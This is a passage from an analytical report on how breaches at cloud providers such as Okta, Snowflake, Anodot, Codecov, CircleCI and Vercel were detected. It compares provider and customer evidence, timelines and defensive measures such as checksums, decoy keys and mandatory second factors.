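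The theory should have looked weaker after BeyondTrust's report, though. Two customers had reported incidents within four days, and in both cases someone had taken over a session that an administrator had recently recorded for Okta. The two companies later described similar traces, including servers at the hosting company LeaseWeb and an outdated version of Chrome. At the time, neither knew the other was a victim, so they could not compare evidence, and Okta was the only party known to have heard from both.

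Okta also had recent experience of intruders reaching customers through its support operation. In January 2022, the hacking group LAPSUS$ took customer data through the account of a support engineer at an Okta contractor.

Marc Maiffret, BeyondTrust's chief technology officer, told TechTarget that Okta did not at first seem to find it plausible that it was the source. He thought its annual conference, held from 3 to 5 October, had contributed to the delay. By his last call with Okta before it confirmed the breach, he said, he had "started to feel a bit like a crazy person" and wondered whether his own team had missed something. (BeyondTrust would later be the provider in a breach of its own.)

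Late in the second week, BeyondTrust set up a decoy Okta environment to attract the intruders. If the intruders had attacked it, Okta would have found it much harder to argue that malware on a customer's laptop was to blame. But Okta confirmed the breach before BeyondTrust needed the results.

A third customer, which Okta has not named, reported suspicious activity on 12 October.

### Fourteen days in the wrong part of the log

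Okta was examining its support system during this period, but Bradbury wrote that it did not spot the suspicious downloads in its logs for 14 days of active investigation.

Okta's support system logged access to a file differently depending on how the user reached it. Viewing the file through a support case produced one type of event, with an ID tied to that file, while opening it from the Files tab produced another type with a different record ID. Okta's investigators looked at who had opened the relevant support cases and then at the log entries linked to those cases. The intruders had used the Files tab, so their access did not appear in those entries.

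The mistake is understandable, since a support engineer would normally start from the case, but a thief who wants files has no reason to read it first. A search for every event involving the HAR file, however it was accessed, should have revealed the intruder.

On 11 October, BeyondTrust asked Okta for logs of access to its support data, and Okta sent some logs two days later. Maiffret said they were missing some requests that BeyondTrust's staff knew they had made in the support portal. The logs therefore could not be a full record of who had accessed the data.

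BeyondTrust's check was better than 1Password's, which had tried a single action and found it in the log. Any customer can compare the log with its own staff's actions, even with no view of the provider's systems, because it knows at least some of what they did there. A missing action proves that the log is incomplete but not that there was a break-in, and BeyondTrust asked for more detailed logs while repeating that Okta's support operation was probably compromised.

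On 13 October, BeyondTrust also gave Okta's security team an internet address that the intruder had used in the attack of 2 October. Okta's investigators could now search the support system for activity from that address, rather than starting from the support cases. By 16 October, they had found the service account and the events they had overlooked. They disabled the account the next day, 18 days after 1Password's report.

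The Record quoted a statement, apparently from Okta, defending the delay on the grounds that the customers' "initial findings only got us so far". This is partly fair, because the decisive clue reached Okta's security team late. But BeyondTrust had seen the Malaysian IP address on the first day in Okta's own log of BeyondTrust's tenant, so Okta had a record of it too. Neither company explains why 11 days passed before the security team had an address to search for.

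The search also worked because the intruders had used the same IP address to enter the support system and to attack BeyondTrust. Okta later published 23 addresses connected with the breach, most of which belonged to commercial VPN services, which hide a user's real location. With that many, the intruders could easily have used separate addresses for Okta and its customers.

### Cloudflare and the missing hours

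On 18 October 2023, Cloudflare, which runs a network that speeds up and protects websites, found an intruder in its Okta tenant. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) wrote in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the intruder had used an administrator's session token from a support ticket and compromised two employees' Okta accounts. Cloudflare noticed the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta notified it, and had already contacted Okta by then.

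Cloudflare discovered the attack on itself before Okta warned it, but Okta already knew about the break-in. It had found the stolen service account on 16 October and disabled it on 17 October. The common belief that Okta learned of the break-in from Cloudflare is mistaken.

Two other claims in Cloudflare's post need correcting. It names BeyondTrust as the first customer to notify Okta, although 1Password had done so three days earlier. The error is understandable, because 1Password did not go public until 23 October, three days after Cloudflare published its post on 20 October. The post also says that the intruders still had access to Okta's support system on 18 October. Okta's timeline contradicts this, and the attack on Cloudflare does not require such access, because an intruder can use a copied token without returning to the system it came from.

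Cloudflare's token may still have worked because Okta missed some of the downloaded files in its first search. On 17 October, Okta cancelled the session tokens in the files that its logs showed the intruders had opened. The next day, it discovered that its logs were missing the final hours of the intruders' access. It ran the query again and, on 19 October, found more files that they had downloaded. It cancelled the tokens in those files and, on the same day, identified Cloudflare as the fifth and last target.

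The most likely explanation is that Cloudflare's file was one of those taken in the final hours, so Okta did not know on 17 October that it had to cancel the token. This is an inference from the order of events, and Okta has not confirmed it. Okta may also have identified Cloudflare simply because Cloudflare had called.

Bradbury attributed the gap to a delay in receiving what he called "customer support vendor logs", which suggests that Okta's support system ran on another company's software. If so, Okta, like its own customers, was investigating a theft with records that someone else supplied, and it assumed the first version was complete.

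Okta could have relied less on those logs by cancelling the tokens in every recent HAR file, whether or not it had evidence that someone had opened the file. Some administrators would have had to log in again, but that seems a minor inconvenience given that Okta had just failed for two weeks to notice downloads in the same system.

Okta found the remaining victim itself and notified it on 18 October, but has not named it. Three of the five customers whose sessions the intruders hijacked had reported suspicious activity before Okta found the break-in, and Cloudflare detected the attack on itself afterwards. On 19 October, 17 days after BeyondTrust's first report, Okta told BeyondTrust that it had been right. The same day, Okta told every customer with a registered security contact whether the incident had affected them.

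### The November revision

In a public notice on 20 October, Okta told customers it had not contacted that there was "no impact to your Okta environment or your support tickets". On 29 November, Okta announced in its *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing for investors, and on its security blog that the intruders had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used the affected support system. Customers whose details were not taken included those in two high-security environments for US government work, which had a separate support system.

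The intruders had obtained the list on 28 September, the first day of their access, by running one of the support system's standard reports. Okta's investigators later ran the same report to see what it contained, but they left the template's filters on and got a much shorter list. After publishing its findings on 3 November, Okta reviewed the work and noticed that the intruders' file was larger than its own copy. When its staff ran the report without the filters, the result was much closer in size to the intruders' file.

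Okta's security records had included the size of the download, so a simple comparison would have caught the error in October. Okta had made a similar mistake with the Files tab. Both times, its investigators retraced an ordinary user's steps and assumed that the intruders had taken the same ones.

Axios' *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023) reported Okta's revised figure, but the two figures measure different harms. The 1% refers to the 134 customers whose support files the intruders accessed, some of which contained live tokens. "Nearly all" refers to a longer list of people, which contained no passwords and, for 99.6% of them, no contact details other than a name and an email address.

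The list was still useful to a thief because it included many Okta administrators. About 6% of Okta's customers did not require their administrators to use a second login factor. KrebsOnSecurity put this at more than 1,000 companies. Any of them might lose control of its logins if an administrator typed a password into a fake page.

None of the customers on the list could have detected this theft, and Okta took two months to find it. Okta later hired the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg, which found no evidence of malicious activity beyond what Okta had already identified. Okta made the firm's report available to customers and partners.

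Okta also changed its product so that an administrator has to log in again if the session moves to a different network. The early version, which customers had to switch on, compared network operators. It would probably have stopped the intruder who used BeyondTrust's session from Malaysia, but perhaps not one who rented a server from the same operator as the victim. In 2024, Bradbury said in The Record's *Okta's security chief on the company's own cyberattack* that such a check would have affected almost all the attacks on Okta's customers over the previous couple of years.

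He also conceded in the interview that Okta had focused on protecting its login service and given its support system less attention, which was "not the right threat model". The company suspended new development for 90 days to deal with the aftermath, according to Computer Weekly's *The Security Interviews*.

### The four credentials Cloudflare did not replace

In October, Cloudflare wrote that it had stopped the intruders before they could establish lasting access. But the intruders had obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials through the Okta breach, and the company had to replace them all but missed four.

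Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff had wrongly believed these four credentials were not in use. One was a token that Moveworks, a workplace software service, used to reach Cloudflare's internal systems remotely. The other three were service accounts. One had administrator rights over Cloudflare's bug database, one could access the company's source code, and one gave access to an Amazon cloud environment that held no customer data.

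The intruders began testing the stolen credentials on 14 November, four weeks after Cloudflare had detected the first attack. They failed to get into Cloudflare's Okta tenant and customer dashboard, but they did get into the Amazon environment. On 15 November, they used the Moveworks token to get through Cloudflare's outer gateway and a service account to enter the bug database and internal wiki. The next day they created an ordinary-looking user account to keep their access if Cloudflare shut down the service account.

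The attackers searched Cloudflare's wiki for terms such as "remote access" and "secret", and opened 202 pages and 36 bug reports. Some of the material described how Cloudflare replaced its secrets and how it responded to the Okta breach. On 22 November, the attackers installed a remote-control program on the server that ran the bug database. Over the following day, they viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 source code repositories and copied 76 of them to that server. Cloudflare could not tell whether they had taken the copies out of its network, so it assumed they had.

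At 15:58 on 23 November, Thanksgiving Day, the intruders added the service account to a group of administrators. An automated alert reached Cloudflare's security team two minutes later, and the team disabled the account within 35 minutes of the alert. Cloudflare did not completely remove the intruders until the next day. They had been active for nine days before the alert. Cloudflare believes they worked for a government and wanted lasting access to the company's global network, which they did not reach.

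This time Cloudflare assumed the worst and replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruders, and wiped and reinstalled every machine in its global network. The intruders had tried and failed to enter a server at a new data centre in São Paulo, so Cloudflare sent the equipment there back to its manufacturers for inspection. They found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced the hardware anyway. The most urgent work lasted until 5 January and occupied much of the company's technical staff.

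Cloudflare had detected the intrusion quickly in October and had a better idea than most of Okta's customers of what the intruders had taken. Replacing an unused credential takes little work, and deleting one takes even less, but Cloudflare mistakenly decided which stolen credentials mattered based on its records of which were in use, and those records were wrong.

Cloudflare was more cautious in 2025, when a breach at a supplier exposed the support cases that customers had sent to Cloudflare. It searched the stolen text for secrets and found 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious activity involving any of them.

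## The Snowflake thefts, 2024

In 2024, thieves copied data belonging to more than 100 customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other businesses' data. The thieves logged in with the customers' own passwords. Investigators found no break-in at Snowflake, whereas the Microsoft and Okta cases both began with a break-in at the provider. Most of the victims seem to have learned of the theft from somebody else.

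Businesses use Snowflake to gather data from their various systems in one place, where analysts can search it. Snowflake has more than 13,000 customers, as Markovic (2026) notes in *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts*. AT&T's account alone contained six months of call and text records for nearly all of its wireless customers.

### Passwords stolen years earlier

Mandiant calls the group UNC5537. It was after money, and apparently had members in North America and at least one in Turkey. Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions* (2024) traces the idea to late 2023, when hackers learned that many large companies protected their Snowflake data with little more than a username and password. The thefts worked like this:

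1. Malware known as an infostealer infected someone's computer and copied the passwords saved in the browser. In several cases the computer belonged to a contractor who also used it for games and pirated software.
2. Criminals sold the stolen passwords in bulk.
3. UNC5537 searched these markets for Snowflake logins and tried them.
4. If a password still worked, the group copied the customer's data.
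5. It then demanded money from the customer, offered the data for sale, or both.

Some of the passwords dated from infections in 2020. According to TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024), an article on the firm's findings, they still worked because the affected customers did not require a second login factor or restrict logins to trusted locations, and many had not changed their passwords for up to four years. Mandiant wrote that the campaign did not depend on "any particularly novel or sophisticated tool, technique, or procedure", according to SiliconANGLE's *Mandiant finds 165 Snowflake customers were targeted in hacking campaign* (2024).

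Mandiant and Snowflake warned roughly 165 organisations that the group might have exposed their data. Mandiant's Charles Carmakal said at the time that the group had got into more than 100 tenants, Cybersecurity Dive reported. US prosecutors now say at least 165 customers were compromised, equal to just over 1% of the customers Snowflake has today. The victims included AT&T, Ticketmaster, the bank Santander, the loan marketplace LendingTree and the retailers Advance Auto Parts and Neiman Marcus.

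### A boast to a researcher

AT&T learned of the theft because one of the hackers told a security researcher. In mid-April 2024, a man believed to be John Erin Binns, an American living in Turkey, contacted the researcher, known as Reddington, and said he had Reddington's AT&T call logs. Reddington checked them and found they were real. Binns allegedly said he had also taken the logs of millions of other customers from a poorly secured Snowflake account. Reddington told Mandiant, and the news reached AT&T indirectly through him, according to a WIRED report reprinted in Beyond Identity's *AT&T paid a hacker $370,000 to delete stolen phone records*.

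AT&T learned of the claim on 19 April, according to its filing to US regulators, which Board Cybersecurity (2024) reproduces. The thieves copied its files from 14 to 25 April, so the theft continued for six days after the warning. AT&T may have needed that time to find the account, and it is unclear how much of Binns's message had reached the company. But if AT&T knew the records came from Snowflake, six days is a long time to leave the account open.

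Mandiant also began its investigation on 19 April, starting with stolen records from a database it had not yet identified. It traced the records to one organisation's Snowflake tenant and told the organisation, which hired Mandiant to investigate further. Mandiant did not name the client, but the matching dates and Reddington's account suggest it was AT&T.

### When Snowflake found out

By 14 May, Mandiant had identified several more Snowflake customers with stolen data. Snowflake said it first became aware of the activity on 23 May, but CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies ‘potentially exposed’ in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* reports that Mandiant and Snowflake notified the police on 22 May. Snowflake may therefore have known a day earlier than it said. Either way, AT&T had known for more than a month, and the US Justice Department had known since at least 9 May, when it allowed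 AT&T to delay telling the public.

It is not clear why nobody told Snowflake in April. Mandiant probably had a duty of confidentiality to its client. A stolen password at a single customer also looks like that customer's own problem, so there may have seemed little reason to involve Snowflake until Mandiant found other victims.

On 24 May, a user called "whitewarlock" offered the first Snowflake customer's data for sale on a Russian-language crime forum, claiming to have records on 30 million Santander customers. The Ticketmaster data followed on 27 May. Snowflake made its first public statement on 30 May, and on 3 June the US agency CISA passed on the company's advice to search for unusual activity (*Snowflake Recommends Customers Take Steps to Prevent Unauthorized Access*, 2024). AT&T did not disclose the theft of its data until 12 July.

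The thefts may have started well before 14 April, the date of Mandiant's earliest evidence. Ticketmaster later dated the first unauthorised activity in its data to 2 April, and prosecutors say the thefts from Snowflake's customers began in February. Both had more time to investigate than Mandiant had when it published its timeline in June, so an earlier start seems more likely.

### Did any victim catch it alone?

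Ticketmaster has the best claim to have detected the theft before Snowflake did. Its parent company, Live Nation, told regulators that on 20 May it had "identified unauthorized activity" in a cloud database, in a filing reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-05-31 Live Nation Entertainment, Inc. Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). The data went on sale a week later, so the listing cannot have alerted the company.

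But Live Nation did not tell regulators how it had identified the activity. Its own monitoring might have caught the intruders, or Mandiant or an extortion demand might have prompted it to look. Ticketmaster's submission to the Maine Attorney General gives a different discovery date, 23 May, the day Snowflake says it became aware of the campaign. Ticketmaster's *Notice of Data Breach* told customers that the activity had lasted from 2 April to 18 May. Even the earlier discovery date, 20 May, is 48 days after the activity began and two days after it ended.

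Santander announced on 14 May that someone had accessed data on its customers in Chile, Spain and Uruguay and on all its current employees. It too went public before the sale listing, which appeared ten days later. Mandiant had identified several victims by 14 May, so it is plausible that someone outside the bank warned it, but there is no direct evidence of this.

Snowflake keeps a history of logins that each customer can search. Datadog Security Labs published a query that lists successful password logins and checks where they came from, so a customer could compare the results with the places where its staff worked. Unlike the Commerce Department after the Microsoft intrusion, Snowflake's customers had a past record to search, but they mostly did not examine it until someone told them to. Many would not have known what to look for. Mandiant's guide to finding abnormal activity in a Snowflake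 tenant, published that June, is 65 pages long, according to SecurityWeek.

### Learning of a theft from the thief

A company doesn't need logs or a baseline to learn of a theft from a boast, a ransom demand or a sale listing. An investigator obtains a sample of the data, checks that it is real, and works out from the contents which database it came from. Reddington could check the data himself because he knew whom he had called.

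This way of detecting a breach only works on thieves who want attention or money, and only after they have copied something. Storm-0558 never offered the State Department's emails for sale, and had no reason to. Thieves can also wait before offering data for sale. Ticketmaster's data appeared on the market almost eight weeks after the first unauthorised activity.

Stolen data also does not say much about how the thief got it. A record copied with a customer's password looks the same as a record copied by someone who has broken into the provider. In late May 2024, as data from one Snowflake customer after another came up for sale, reports circulated that hackers had compromised Snowflake itself. That was a reasonable suspicion, since a break-in at Snowflake would have explained all the thefts at once. (A sale listing would raise the same question about Oracle Cloud in 2025, where customers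 confirmed a breach the provider denied.)

### Was Snowflake itself compromised?

Snowflake rejected the reports on 30 May. It said it had no evidence that a flaw or breach in its product had caused the thefts, and that there was no "master" interface through which anyone could have extracted customers' passwords. Mandiant and the security firm CrowdStrike joined it in a statement a few days later, and both stood by that conclusion when they finished their investigations in July.

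Snowflake was cooperating closely with both firms and had an obvious interest in the answer, so their agreement alone would not settle the matter. But Mandiant had also worked for the victims, who would have been glad to blame Snowflake, and it traced every one of their cases it handled to exposed passwords. At least 79.7% of the accounts UNC5537 used had appeared in earlier credential leaks. The absence of the rest from known leaks is not evidence of another route, because nobody has a complete list of stolen passwords. One of the hackers has since pleaded guilty to using stolen logins. Together, these facts are strong evidence that the thieves did not need to break into Snowflake.

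The thieves also got into a demonstration account that belonged to a former Snowflake employee, which had no second login factor either. Snowflake said the account held no sensitive data and was not connected to its production or corporate systems.

The case fits the pattern of the earlier ones poorly. The intruders entered customers' tenants but, as far as anyone has found, never the provider's own systems, so customers had no compromise of the provider to trace. For AT&T, and probably for most of the other customers, an outsider saw the first sign. AT&T did know about the thefts before Snowflake did, but it knew only that someone had stolen from AT&T.

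### What Snowflake could have seen

Snowflake faced criticism that did not depend on anyone having hacked it. In a July 2024 letter published by the U.S. Senate (2024), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked its chief executive why the company had not detected the thefts in time to prevent them and why it had not required a second login factor. They criticized the customers at least as harshly, saying that the customers' failures "seemingly reflect gross negligence".

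A customer that checked its login history would have found one or two strange logins, but Snowflake could see every customer's logins, and the strange ones had something in common. While investigating, Snowflake found increased activity beginning in mid-April "from a subset of IP addresses and suspicious clients" (the programs used to connect), as quoted in The Verge Today's *Ticketmaster santander data breach snowflake cloud storage*.

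Unlike any single customer, a provider can notice when a bank, a ticket seller and a car parts retailer all start to receive logins from the same unfamiliar address, even if it does not know where each customer's staff are.

The pattern was probably harder to see before the investigation. Snowflake described it after it began investigating, when it presumably knew which addresses to search for, and Okta's investigators also succeeded only once they had an address. Unrelated companies can innocently share an address if their staff use the same commercial VPN, and a more careful group could have used a different address for each victim. Still, the records went back to mid-April, and Snowflake says it learned of the campaign on 23 May. Only Snowflake could have run an automatic check for new addresses logging in to many unrelated tenants, which might have protected some of the later victims.

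Snowflake's position on the second login factor in 2024 was essentially that customers were responsible for their own passwords, which follows the usual split of duties between provider and customer. It said that anyone with a customer's credentials might be able to get into that customer's account, and that it had promptly told the customers it believed were affected. It urged everyone to turn on a second factor and restrict logins to trusted locations.

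That defence would be stronger if Snowflake had made the precaution easy to impose. It didn't announce a policy that let an administrator require a second factor from every user in the company's account until July 2024, after the thefts. The victims could instead have restricted the locations from which users could log in, but they hadn't done that either, so they deserve a good part of the blame. But a provider should expect customers to leave an optional safeguard off, as more than 100 companies did here, including some of the largest in the world, and it can fix the problem for everyone at once.

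### Compulsory second factors

Snowflake did fix it, in stages:

- From October 2024, it required a second factor by default for human users in newly created accounts. It also raised the minimum length of new passwords from 8 characters to 14.
- In December 2024, it announced that it would block logins that relied on a password alone by November 2025. Krebs on Security's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026) reports that a second factor is now mandatory on all accounts.
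- It introduced a service that takes lists of leaked passwords from security firms, checks whether any of them still work for its customers' users, and blocks those that do, as Snowflake explained when it released the feature.

The last of these might have prevented many of the 2024 thefts even without a second factor, because many of the accounts had already appeared in leaks. A customer could check its own passwords against the same lists, but Snowflake can do it for thousands of companies that never would.

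Prosecutors have convicted two of the main participants. Connor Moucka, a Canadian software engineer, pleaded guilty in August 2026 and was due to be sentenced on 27 October. According to the US Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*, the group collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms and cost the victim companies over $9.5 million. In September, a federal court in Seattle sentenced Cameron Wagenius, who took part while a US soldier, to 70 months in prison. Sources quoted in Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (2026) say Binns has obtained Turkish citizenship, which protects him from extradition.

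AT&T had paid a hacker $370,000 to delete its records. Immediately after Moucka's arrest in late 2024, Wagenius posted what he claimed were the AT&T call logs of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

### Anodot's tokens, 2026

When Snowflake began to require a second factor in 2024, it exempted service accounts. Other companies' products often connect to a customer's Snowflake data through these accounts, using tokens that a thief can steal.

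In April 2026, someone used tokens stolen in a break-in at Anodot, an analytics company whose software reads data from its customers' cloud services, to copy data from more than a dozen companies. Most of the thefts were from Snowflake tenants, according to RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers* (2026), an alert from a threat-sharing group for retailers and hotels. Snowflake again said that nobody had compromised its own systems.

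In 2026, Snowflake appears to have noticed the activity itself, unlike in 2024, when Mandiant had to tell it. teiss' *Data theft attacks hit Snowflake customers following SaaS integrator breach* reports that the company identified unusual activity in a small number of accounts linked to one outside product, secured the accounts that might be affected, and sent customers advice. The pattern may have been easier to spot than in 2024 because all the stolen tokens belonged to the same product.

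Snowflake may not have been the first to detect the theft, though. According to *Supply chain-driven data theft in SaaS* (Cardiet, 2026), Anodot reported widespread outages in its connections to Snowflake and two Amazon services on 4 April, three days before the press reported the thefts. Because the outages affected both companies' services, the cause was probably at Anodot. Anodot might have discovered the theft and been shutting off its own tokens, but it might equally have had a technical fault or been seeing the effects of the intrusion without understanding them.

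Detection came too late for some of the victims, whoever noticed first. ShinyHunters, the extortion group that had also advertised Ticketmaster's data in 2024, named the video game company Rockstar Games on its leak site on 11 April and set a deadline of 14 April. Some of the company's data leaked after the deadline. At the end of April, the video platform Vimeo confirmed that it had lost data through Anodot, mostly video titles and technical information, according to ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Linked to Anodot Incident, Impacting Some User Data* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Affecting 119,000 Users* (2026) reports that ShinyHunters later published more than 106 gigabytes of Vimeo's data, including the email addresses of about 119,000 people.

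Unlike the 2024 campaign, the Anodot thefts began with a compromised provider, though it was Anodot rather than Snowflake. Even if Vimeo had kept every password safe and required a second factor from all its staff, the thieves would still have got in with Anodot's token. In Vimeo's logs, their activity might have looked much like Anodot's normal activity.

In October 2026, hackers took over notifications in the fashion retailer ASOS's app and claimed to have compromised the company's Snowflake tenant. ASOS said the hackers might have accessed customers' details, as Waqas (2026) reported in *ASOS Hackers Hijack App Notifications, Claim Snowflake Data Breach*.

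## Codecov, CircleCI and Vercel, which held customers' secrets

Anodot lost tokens that gave access to its customers' Snowflake data. Services that build and host software hold many more such secrets. Customers gave the first warning of break-ins at two of these services, Codecov in 2021 and CircleCI in 2022. A customer of a third, Vercel, says he received a warning nine days before the company announced a breach in April 2026, but the evidence is weak.

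### Why these services need passwords

Programmers may change a large program many times a day. After each change, a build service fetches the source code, builds and tests the program, and often installs the new version on the customer's servers. This process runs unattended, so the customer supplies the necessary passwords in advance. The service might hold a token for reading the code, a key to the customer's cloud account and a database password. A hosting platform, which runs the finished website, needs similar secrets to reach the customer's database or take payments.

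Customers usually store these secrets as environment variables, named values that a program can read while it runs. According to *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis by the security firm Trend Micro, a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 of them, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials on the platform.

Most of these secrets give access to systems that the build service or platform does not run, so it cannot see what a thief does with them, but someone else often can. If a thief uses a stolen Amazon key, the customer's Amazon log records it, much as the stolen Okta tokens left traces in the tenants of Okta's customers.

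### The script that did not match

Codecov measures how much of a program's code its tests run. To send their results, customers' build machines downloaded a script called the Bash Uploader from Codecov's website and ran it. The script could read all the environment variables on the machine.

By 31 January 2021, an intruder had obtained a key to Codecov's storage at Google. Codecov had accidentally left the key in a public software package. The intruder used it to add one line to the Bash Uploader. The line, reproduced in Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), sent the environment variables of the machine running the uploader, and the address of the customer's source code, to a server outside Codecov. It stopped trying after half a second and ignored any error, so the build continued as usual.

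A customer discovered the change on 1 April by comparing checksums, which are short strings computed from a file's contents. The customer used SHA-256, which produces a 64-character string for a file of any length. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

Codecov kept the script in its Google storage and published the correct checksums on GitHub. As Hu (2021) explains in *Validating the Bash Script on CI*, the customer's machine downloads the script, calculates its checksum and compares it with the one on GitHub for that version. The stolen key let the intruder change the script but not the checksums. If Codecov had kept the checksums in the same storage, the intruder could have replaced them too.

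The customer emailed Codecov, which removed the line the same day, according to its *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021). BeyondTrust waited 17 days for Okta to confirm its suspicions, but this customer had evidence that Codecov could check in a minute. The customer had also found the source, because the altered file came from Codecov's website, and it did not need a baseline or Codecov's logs.

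One careful customer was enough to expose the problem because everyone downloaded the script from the same place. Codecov claimed to have more than 30,000 enterprise customers, according to the news site The Stack, but it took 60 days for one to report it. This was partly bad luck, since the script was altered only some of the time, in 108 separate periods, and a customer who checked between them would have found nothing wrong. But it was probably mostly because hardly anyone checked. Codecov later conceded that its instructions for the check had been hard to find, and that not all of its own integrations with other build services had performed it. Codecov could also have run the comparison itself every few minutes, but it set up an alert for changes to the script only after the breach.

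Unlike most ways of detecting a breach, a checksum can also prevent the harm. A build machine that compared the checksums before running the script would have stopped and kept its secrets. But if the intruder had changed the script before Codecov calculated its checksum, the checksums would have matched. A checksum also can't detect a thief who only copies a file, because copying does not change it.

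### What the stolen secrets opened

Codecov warned its customers on 15 April, two weeks after the report. It said it had needed time to give them accurate information and had been coordinating with federal investigators. That is a weak excuse for the whole delay, because the stolen secrets still worked and Codecov could have told customers to replace them before it knew every detail. On 29 April, it released a partial list of the variables the intruder had probably taken, according to CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021).

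The communications company Twilio (2021) replaced its exposed credentials after Codecov's warning, looked for signs of misuse, and found none. On 22 April, GitHub told Twilio that the attacker had copied some of Twilio's code repositories before the warning. One contained a small number of customers' email addresses. Twilio does not say whether the copying happened during the two-week delay, so it is unclear whether an earlier warning would have prevented it.

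HashiCorp, which makes tools for running cloud systems, had to replace the key it used to sign its software releases (HashiCorp, *HCSEC-2021-12*, 2021). Anyone who stole the key could have signed altered software that customers would have accepted as genuine.

A year later, GitHub detected thefts from two other services, the hosting platform Heroku and the build service Travis CI. GitHub gives such services tokens that let them read a customer's code without the customer's password. On 12 April 2022, GitHub's security team found that someone had used a stolen Amazon key to enter the systems of npm, a GitHub-owned service that distributes software packages. According to GitHub's *Security alert* (2022), the intruder had probably found the key in private npm code downloaded with a stolen token issued to Heroku or Travis CI.

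GitHub then searched its whole platform for misuse of tokens issued to the two services and found that the intruder had copied private code from dozens of organisations. It told both services on 13 and 14 April. *CircleCI's unnoticed holiday security breach* (Gergely, 2023) reports that Heroku had lost the tokens on 7 April without its security team noticing. Heroku did not discover until 16 May that the intruder had also taken other secrets from a second database.

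GitHub was well placed to find the source of the leak in this case. It was one of the victims, because it used the affected applications itself, but it could also see tokens in use across every customer's account. It knew which service it had issued each token to, so it knew where to look.

### CircleCI's holiday break-in

In December 2022, an intruder stole customers' secrets from CircleCI, a build service with more than a million users. CircleCI (2023) gives this timeline:

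- **16 December:** Malware infected an engineer's laptop, and CircleCI's antivirus software missed it. The malware stole the engineer's session token.
- **19 December:** The intruder explored CircleCI's systems.
- **22 December:** He copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys.
- **29 December:** A customer reported suspicious activity involving its GitHub token.
- **30 December:** CircleCI, working with GitHub, learned that someone had compromised the token.
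- **31 December:** CircleCI began to replace all its customers' GitHub tokens, which took until 7 January.
- **4 January:** CircleCI worked out how the intruder had got in, shut down the engineer's access and told customers to replace all their secrets.

CircleCI had encrypted the stolen data, but the intruder took the encryption keys from a running program. A build service has to decrypt its customers' secrets to use them, so an intruder who gets far enough into its systems can probably decrypt them too.

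The customer, which CircleCI has not named, saw the first sign, and CircleCI traced it to the laptop within six days. CircleCI responded better than Okta did the following year. It began to replace every customer's GitHub token before it knew whether the thief had taken more than one, whereas Okta at first cancelled only the tokens in files it knew the intruders had opened. But CircleCI did not warn customers about their other secrets until 4 January, 13 days after the theft, and may not have realised until then that those secrets had been stolen too.

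Even after its investigation, CircleCI wrote that "there is no way for us to know" whether the thief had used a customer's secrets elsewhere. Fewer than five customers had reported such misuse. The true number could be higher, since customers had to notice the misuse in their own logs to report it.

Replacing the secrets was a lot of work because customers had to disable each one on the system it opened, create a new one with the same permissions and add it to CircleCI without breaking the build. *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023), by Britain's Ministry of Justice, records that the ministry learned of the breach from CircleCI's alert and took 673 hours, or four weeks, to finish its repairs. HashiCorp had to replace signing keys for the second time in under two years, although its *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023) reports no sign that anyone had got into its systems.

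Some build services don't hold these secrets. Gergely gives the example of Buildkite, whose customers run builds on their own machines and keep their code and secrets there. Buildkite still receives some information, such as the names of changed files, but an intruder would find much less to steal.

### A decoy key

At least one CircleCI customer had an earlier sign of the theft. On 27 December, two days before the report that started CircleCI's investigation, security engineer Daniel Hückmann received an automatic email alert that someone had used one of his Amazon keys. The key was a decoy he had placed in his CircleCI account so that he would be alerted if anyone tried it (Moisset, 2023, *Supply chain security incident at CircleCI*).

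A decoy key is easier to interpret than a log. It has no normal use, so any use is suspicious, and its owner doesn't need a baseline like the State Department's. If the owner has stored the key in only one place, the alarm also shows where the thief found it. But it doesn't show how the thief got in. Hückmann would have received the same email if someone had stolen his own CircleCI password.

Hückmann described the alert publicly on 4 January, according to SC Media (2023). CircleCI's incident report does not mention it, and it is unclear whether he had contacted the company before then. The Stack (2023) reported that decoys had also alerted other customers to the misuse of Amazon credentials.

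Hückmann also published the internet address from which someone had used his key, so that other customers could search their Amazon logs for it. CircleCI had not yet released any such indicators. When it later published eight addresses, the one Hückmann had found was not among them. The thief may have used one set of addresses to break into CircleCI and another to try the stolen keys. If so, only customers could have supplied the second set.

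Decoys work only if the thief tries them on a system that reports the attempt. A thief has to present a stolen Amazon key to Amazon to gain anything from it, but might run stolen model weights only on his own machines.

### Vercel and Context.ai

Vercel hosts websites and applications. On 19 April 2026, it announced that an intruder had reached some of its internal systems. Vercel (2026) traced the intrusion to Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee had used. The intruder took over the employee's Google work account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, then moved into Vercel's internal systems and listed and decrypted customers' environment variables.

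Vercel customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading it back. Vercel says the intruder obtained variables without this mark, and in April it had found no evidence that he had read any with it. But Trend Micro noted that the setting was off by default, so customers had to turn it on for each secret. Snowflake's customers also had to opt in to requiring a second login factor, and many had not. Vercel has since announced stronger defaults.

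On 17 February, password-stealing malware infected a device that allegedly belonged to a Context.ai employee, according to The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool*. In March, Context.ai noticed an intruder in its Amazon environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment.

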